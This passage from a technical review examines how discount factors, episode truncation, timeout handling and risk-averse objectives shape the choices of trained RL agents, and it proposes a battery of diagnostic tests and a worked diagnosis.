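Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, studied when to make such a cutoff and found that a well-timed one helps. A model that has lost track of what it knows tends to repeat itself or ask useless questions, and these unproductive turns can reduce the credit that training gives to good questions asked earlier. Their method, T³, ends a training episode once progress has stalled. It clearly improved results in 14 of 18 comparisons across tasks and algorithms.

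The CircuitDecoding task shows the effect of cutting episodes off too soon. The agent must identify hidden logic circuits from a pool of ten candidates by testing inputs and eliminating candidates that give the wrong output. Zou and colleagues trained the agent with PPO and compared stopping rules, including some that cut episodes off at random.

| When training episodes stopped early | Correct answers |
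|---|---|
| Never | 61.7% |
| After 2 turns without eliminating a candidate | 69.2% |
| After 3 such turns | 77.8% |
| After 4 such turns | 79.3% |
| At random, 10% chance per step | 69.0% |
| At random, 20% chance per step | 57.5% |
| At random, 50% chance per step | 13.2% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that overly strict rules may end episodes too soon, suppressing early exploratory actions and giving agents less to learn from. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they don't measure how many exploratory questions the agents asked.

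If an interrupted episode earns nothing, random cutoffs also act as a discount. A 50% chance of interruption at each step is equivalent to γ = 0.5, so the reward for a solution that must survive six such steps is multiplied by 0.016, compared with 0.53 when the chance is 10%. An agent trained this way would have good reason to guess early, and to an observer it would seem to prefer gambling to gathering evidence.

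But heavy truncation isn't always harmful. In a task where the agent infers a user's taste in films, random cutoffs with a 20% or 50% chance at each step gave scores of 43.3 and 44.7, slightly above the 42.0 without cutoffs. The score dropped only at 80%, to 39.0. In a task with yes-or-no questions about a strange story, the best results came from a rule that soon cut off nearly every training episode. Zou and colleagues suggest that early stopping suits tasks with an unlimited range of possible answers, where an agent easily gets lost, and that later stopping suits tasks with a short list of candidates.

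### Steps in the answer and dates in the question

All these experiments measure the length and accuracy of a model's answers. None of them tests how the model chooses between stated lotteries, such as $50 today or an even chance of $120 next month, so a change in length or accuracy is not evidence of a change in those choices.

The training objective doesn't imply impatience about dates either. A token discount applies to steps in the model's own answer, not to dates mentioned in the question. Writing "today" takes about as many tokens as writing "next month", and the reward arrives when the answer ends, whichever option the model picks. A model trained with a low γ would become impatient about dates only if a habit of brevity somehow generalised into a preference for getting money sooner.

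Token discounts and length limits can also affect choices more directly, by reducing how much working a model does. Comparing two lotteries takes some arithmetic, and a discount or a tight limit creates an incentive to skip it. If a calculation takes 140 tokens and raises the chance of a correct comparison from 80% to 90%, it isn't worth doing at γ = 0.999, because the delay reduces the discounted reward by 13%, while the improved accuracy raises the expected reward by only 12.5%. A model that skips the calculation may choose whichever option looks familiar or safe. Something similar may have happened in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' short coin game, where the reasoning models switched to the safe coin when they were prompted, rather than trained, to think as little as possible.

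## How can one tell what lies behind a trained agent's choice?

The discount factor in an agent's configuration file doesn't always determine how much the agent's behaviour favours later rewards, so checking it may not be enough to explain a choice. A small test with γ = 0 shows why.

### An agent that should ignore the next step

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that action and on its previous one, which it can't observe.

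| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so cooperating gives a higher discounted return only if γ is above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, although it then receives −1/2 per step while a constant cooperator receives 0. Someone who saw an agent cooperate steadily would conclude that its γ was at least 1/2.

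Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. With γ = 0, these agents almost always defected, as they should. The researchers then used *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and varies their learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though each still learned with γ = 0.

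Copying was based on the reward from the last step of each interval. If an interval has more than one step, that reward depends partly on what the agent did the step before. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −1/2, so copying favours cooperators. The discount factor does not affect this comparison.

Agents sometimes cooperated even when copying took place at every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. In their example, five agents cooperate until one switches to defection. It earns 1/2, and the algorithm copies it over a cooperator. At the next step the original defector earns −1/2, while its copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. One step later both defectors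 earn −1/2 and the cooperators earn 0, so the algorithm copies a cooperator over a defector.

A control experiment instead used REINFORCE as the outer optimizer, adjusting the agents to raise their total reward over each interval. The agents cooperated only when intervals were longer than one step. An engineer who trains twenty agents with γ = 0.9 and keeps the one with the best undiscounted score applies the same kind of selection pressure by hand, though more weakly because they select only once.

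Q-learning could fail the test without any selection between agents. In 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0, it learned to cooperate most of the time. These runs used a contrived start, with one invented memory of repeated defection and a first step that followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

The failures come from averaging over a changing policy. The agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it chose its less favoured action on 5% of steps. During a mostly cooperative phase, defecting earns 0.45 on average and cooperating earns −0.05. During a mostly defecting phase, defecting earns −0.45 and cooperating earns −0.95. Defecting is better by 0.5 in both phases, but most of the cooperation happens in the first phase, when both actions earn more, and most of the defection happens in the second. If the phases last equally long, the pooled averages are about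 −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so cooperation wrongly looks better.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the agents through parallel copies of the environment, so an agent's cooperation benefits whichever agent arrives next. With swapping, none of 30 Q-learning runs ended in majority cooperation. Cooperation under population-based training fell to near the baseline, except in a population of 10 with copying at every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Swapping also failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster.

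This task is tiny, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. But it means an engineer who wants to explain an agent's choice needs to know how the agent was selected as well as its γ.

### Half of the discount goes missing

Many widely used algorithms also don't apply γ in the way their stated objective requires. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. For the discounted return, that direction is the average of

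Σ γ^t · ψₜ · Qₜ

where ψₜ is the parameter change that makes the action at step t more likely, and Qₜ is the expected discounted return from that step onwards. The discount enters twice. Inside Qₜ it reduces the rewards that follow the action, and the outer γ^t reduces the weight of the whole decision because it came late in the episode. Common implementations keep the inner discount and drop the outer one.

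*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives the usual reason for omitting the outer factor, which is that it shrinks the updates for late steps too much. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of 0.007. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) therefore treats the update without this factor as a biased approximation to the undiscounted objective.

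Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any objective. They also construct an example with γ = 0 in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. In this example, the agent makes two decisions but has only one policy parameter, so it must choose action A with the same probability in both.

| Decision | Reward for action A | Reward for action B | Reward that follows A | Reward that follows B |
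|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 | none | none |
| Second | −2 | +2 | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing A gives both the better immediate reward at the start and the higher total, 99 against −99 for B. The correct gradient for γ = 0 includes only the first decision and favours A by 2. The shortened update adds the second decision at full weight but omits the ±100 that follows it, so that decision favours B by 4. The sum favours B by 2, and the agent learns to choose B every time. No value of γ explains this behaviour, which is neither impatient nor far-sighted.

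Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in *Stable-Baselines* leave out the outer factor. Only one of the eight papers behind them mentions this. The proof doesn't cover all eight algorithms, because it concerns one particular update, computed from complete episodes under the current policy, and several of the algorithms change that update in other ways. Nota and Thomas also point out that methods without the outer factor have worked well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

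Omitting the factor should do less harm when the policy can treat each state separately. The agent then still learns each decision from that decision's discounted consequences, and the omission mainly changes how fast it learns in different states. In the example, the harm arises because one parameter controls two decisions that push it in opposite directions. State aliasing creates the same situation, and so can a neural network that responds similarly to similar states.

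### A battery of tests

An engineer cannot identify the cause from the configured γ or a single choice, and so has to vary one feature of the choice at a time. The table gives the predictions for four causes. The deadline column assumes an undiscounted agent with a clock, the timeout column assumes an agent without a clock, and the last column assumes an agent with γ below 1 that maximises entropic risk.

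| Test | Discounting alone | Real deadline | Timeouts recorded as endings | Risk-averse objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff or gamble, both paid now | neutral | neutral | neutral | prefers the sure payoff |
| Same pair, both delayed equally | no change | no change until the date passes the deadline | no change | aversion fades |
| Fixed prize, date fixed or random | prefers the random date | prefers the date likelier to fall in time | prefers the random date, more than the configured γ implies | weaker preference for the random date, or a reversal |
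| Same choice with less time left | no change | changes | no change | changes only if the agent tracks elapsed time |
| Every reward reversed in sign | every ranking reverses | every ranking reverses | every ranking reverses | still prefers the sure payoff when both are paid now |
| Retraining with a higher γ | waits longer, as γ^t predicts | still reacts to the time left | waits longer, but less than γ^t predicts | still averse to immediate gambles |
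| Retraining with bootstrapping at timeouts | no change | wrongly ignores the deadline | waits longer | no change |

Economists have a standard format for measuring attitudes to risk when the lotteries share a date. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes Holt and Laury's 2002 list of ten pairs of lotteries, in which the riskier lottery becomes more attractive with each line. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the riskier lottery between the fourth and fifth lines, and a risk-averse one switches later. In Holt and Laury's studies, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse. The switching point is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it shows the strength of the attitude as well as its direction.

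The size of the payoffs matters. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) tested simulated agents whose winnings accumulated from one gamble to the next. Agents with different risk preferences began to choose alike as their wealth moved away from zero, so the experiment had to keep payoffs small. An engineer can avoid this convergence by starting every choice from the same wealth.

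Delaying both payoffs equally also tests for preference reversal, which exponential discounting rules out. If the agent chooses the earlier of two certain payoffs but switches to the later one when both are delayed, its discount weights are probably hyperbolic.

The best way to vary the time left is to change only the clock reading in the agent's input. This test can't distinguish a real deadline from timeouts recorded as endings.

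Reversing the sign of every reward is an exact test of risk neutrality. This reverses the sign of each option's average return, so a risk-neutral agent must reverse its ranking of the options. If it preferred a sure gain of 50 to a gamble, it must prefer the gamble when the same amounts are losses. A risk-averse agent may take the sure amount both times. The agent needs training on losses before the test, because an agent trained only on gains has no basis for valuing losses.

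Retraining needs several random seeds for each setting and the same rule each time for choosing which agent to keep. Without a consistent rule, a change in selection could be mistaken for an effect of γ, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Using several seeds also helps expose learning errors, which have no column of their own because they don't predict any particular choice. If agents with identical settings choose differently, or their choices change with more exploration, the objective probably doesn't explain those choices. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence that it does, because poor exploration can keep every run from reaching a late prize.

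### One diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has trained an agent with γ = 0.99, no clock and 200-step episodes. The agent can take a certain reward of 40 now or a 50% chance of 120 after 30 steps, and it takes the 40. At the configured γ, the gamble is worth 60 × 0.99³⁰ = 44.4, so the agent should have gambled.

The engineer repeats the offer with other sure amounts. The agent takes 39 or more and gambles if the sure amount is 38 or less. Three explanations fit that switching point almost equally well:

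- The objective is risk-averse, with an entropic coefficient β of 0.0064 applied to the whole return.
- The software records timeouts as terminations, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.99 × (1 − 1/200) = 0.985.
- Some other part of the code has set γ to 0.985.

The table gives the sure immediate amount at which each explanation predicts a switch.

| Alternative to the sure amount | Risk-averse objective | Timeouts recorded as endings | γ set to 0.985 |
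|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 120 after 30 steps | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| Even chance of 120 now | 48.8 | 60 | 60 |
| Certain 120 after 30 steps | 88.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| Original gamble, after retraining with a 1,000-step limit | 38.2 | 43.1 | 38.1 |
| Original gamble, after retraining with corrected timeouts | 38.2 | 44.4 | 38.1 |

The engineer first removes the delay. The agent switches at 60, the gamble's average, so it isn't averse to the risk itself. The engineer then offers a certain 120 after 30 steps, which involves delay but no risk, and the agent switches at about 76. The weight on a reward 30 steps away is therefore 76/120 = 0.63, and the discount factor per step is the thirtieth root of that, 0.985. The agent switches at the same amounts whether the offer comes at step 10 or step 190, so it isn't reacting to the time left.

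Two explanations remain, and observing more choices won't separate them in practice, because under both the agent discounts at 0.985 per step. The engineer has to examine the training instead, and reading the code may be enough. If it isn't, the engineer can retrain with a 1,000-step limit, which should move the switching point to 43.1 if timeouts are the cause and leave it unchanged if they aren't. Suppose it moves to 43. The engineer then corrects the timeout targets, retrains with the original 200-step limit, and finds a switching point of 44. The agent now turns down the sure 40 and gambles, as it should under its configured γ.

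The predictions for mishandled timeouts are only as accurate as the assumptions behind the averaging formula. The two switching points that matter most, 38 and 44, are only about 15% apart, and in real measurements, errors in learned values could easily hide a gap of that size in a single run. Two causes may also act at once. If the agent were also mildly risk-averse, it would switch below 60 on the immediate gamble but still at about 76 on the certain payoff, so these two tests would measure the two effects separately.

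### When the reward is unknown as well

The engineer in this example knew the rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, but several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the agent is risk-neutral and γ is known. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Rescaling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, and quite different reward functions can share a best policy.

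An unknown discount factor makes this worse. Suppose an agent's reward is the number of coins it receives raised to the power a. It then values x coins now as much as z coins after t steps if

x = z · γ^(t/a)

Choices between certain payments reveal only γ^(1/a), not γ and a separately. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a = 1 makes practically the same choices as one with γ = 0.995 and a = 0.5. An immediate gamble can distinguish them. In exchange for an even chance of 120 coins, the first agent would accept no less than 60 coins for certain, while the second would accept as little as 30.

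The gamble shows that the second agent is cautious about coins, but not whether the caution comes from its reward function or from a risk-averse objective. Delaying both options equally can help distinguish the two. Caution from a reward function of this form stays the same at any delay, while an agent that maximises discounted entropic risk becomes less cautious as the delay grows.

An analyst who infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour can get them badly wrong by assuming a value for the discount factor γ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that many methods are not robust to any error in γ, however small. The result covers every model of behaviour that *potential shaping* leaves unchanged. Shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step. If rewards are discounted by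 the same γ, these additions cancel along any path and the best policy stays the same, but they don't cancel for any other γ.

Suppose the cart's track has a siding where Φ = 10,000, and Φ is zero everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, entering the siding adds 9,900 to the reward. Leaving it a step later subtracts 10,000, which is discounted to 9,900 at the time of entry. The two amounts cancel, so an analyst who assumes γ = 0.99 can't tell this reward function from the true one. But if the agent discounts at 0.985, the penalty for leaving is discounted to 9,850. Each visit then gains 50, and an agent trained on the inferred reward might repeatedly enter and leave the siding.

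Two papers differ somewhat on how much such errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proved an earlier version of the result, predicted that a nearly correct γ would lead to nearly correct policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that for a wide range of models, even an arbitrarily small error in γ removes the guarantee. The siding example suggests how both could be right. The gain per visit is only 0.005 × Φ, so the error is large only if the inferred reward contains enormous numbers that cancel. The agent's behaviour doesn't rule out such numbers, but an analyst can rule them out with good reason to believe that rewards are small.

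Hyperbolic discounting also makes choices harder to interpret, because an agent can favour a plan at the start and then value its remaining steps negatively. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

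Three agents with the same reward and the same discount function can behave differently when deciding whether to join a gym. An agent that recalculates at each step joins and then goes home. One that keeps to its plan joins and exercises, and one that foresees its change of mind never joins. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward to determine its optimal policy. Most trained agents discount exponentially, so this result matters mainly for inferring people's preferences.

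Other results are more encouraging, but they rely on seeing the agent in more than one setting. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. How often such an agent takes each action shows both which action it rates highest and how much better it rates one than another. An observer who sees the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover that reward up to a constant. An engineer can meet the first condition by retraining the agent with a different discount factor, which isn't possible when studying a person.

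In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) treat an agent's risk measure as unknown too, along with its costs and discount factor. The observer designs a series of environments and sees the agent's best policy in each. Under some technical assumptions, any two candidate combinations of costs, risk measure and discount factor imply different best policies in some environment. Even randomly chosen environments therefore identify the right combination eventually, and in simulations well-designed ones did so much faster. The proof requires that the agent acts optimally and that the true combination is on a finite list of candidates. Similarly, in the diagnosis above, a test could identify mishandled timeouts only if the engineer had listed them as a possible cause.

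When a model of choice omits the true cause, the error isn't obvious, because other parameters absorb that cause's effect. Gagne and Dayan showed this with data from 792 people who each made 200 two-stage choices for uncertain rewards. A model that allowed for risk aversion fitted about 40% of them better than one that ranked options by average reward. Fitting these risk-averse participants with a model that left out risk made them look like slower learners with a stronger habit of repeating their last choice. Fitting it to simulated choosers without that habit gave the same false result.

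Even the full model recovered risk attitudes imperfectly. When Gagne and Dayan simulated choices with known levels of risk aversion and refitted the model to those choices, the rank correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.71.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

A search of the preprint literature found no study that trained agents at several discount factors and then measured their choices between lotteries. The predictions for discounting in this battery therefore come from the mathematics and from related experiments.

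The closest study varied the agents' attitude to risk and kept the discount factor fixed at γ = 0.95. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained five agents with objectives ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Each agent chose 20 times between an option with a fixed payoff and one with a random payoff. In the final round, the more risk-averse agents generally took the random option only when its average payoff was higher.

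However, the agent with the risk-neutral objective appeared slightly risk-averse, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to random exploration during training. The two risk-averse agents also chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this. A slight preference for the sure payoff is therefore weak evidence of a risk-averse objective, and anyone using such a test should compare the agent with one known to have a neutral objective.

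*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains language models towards risk aversion and tests them on gambles over changes in wealth. Its test prompt gives dollar amounts but no payment dates, so the test doesn't vary the delay and corresponds to the first row of the battery. The prompt also tells the model to think briefly and never to recheck its reasoning, which might itself affect the choices.

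In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 13,000 risky-choice problems and rewarded it according to how closely it predicted the share of people who chose each option. Its answers are therefore forecasts of human choices and don't reveal a preference of its own.

The missing experiment would need only a simple environment and agents that are identical except for γ. Each agent would choose between a certain immediate reward and an even chance of 120 after 30 steps. It should prefer the certain reward once that reward exceeds 2.5 at γ = 0.9, 12.9 at γ = 0.95, 44.4 at γ = 0.99 and 58.2 at γ = 0.999. If the gamble paid immediately, the threshold should be 60 for every agent.
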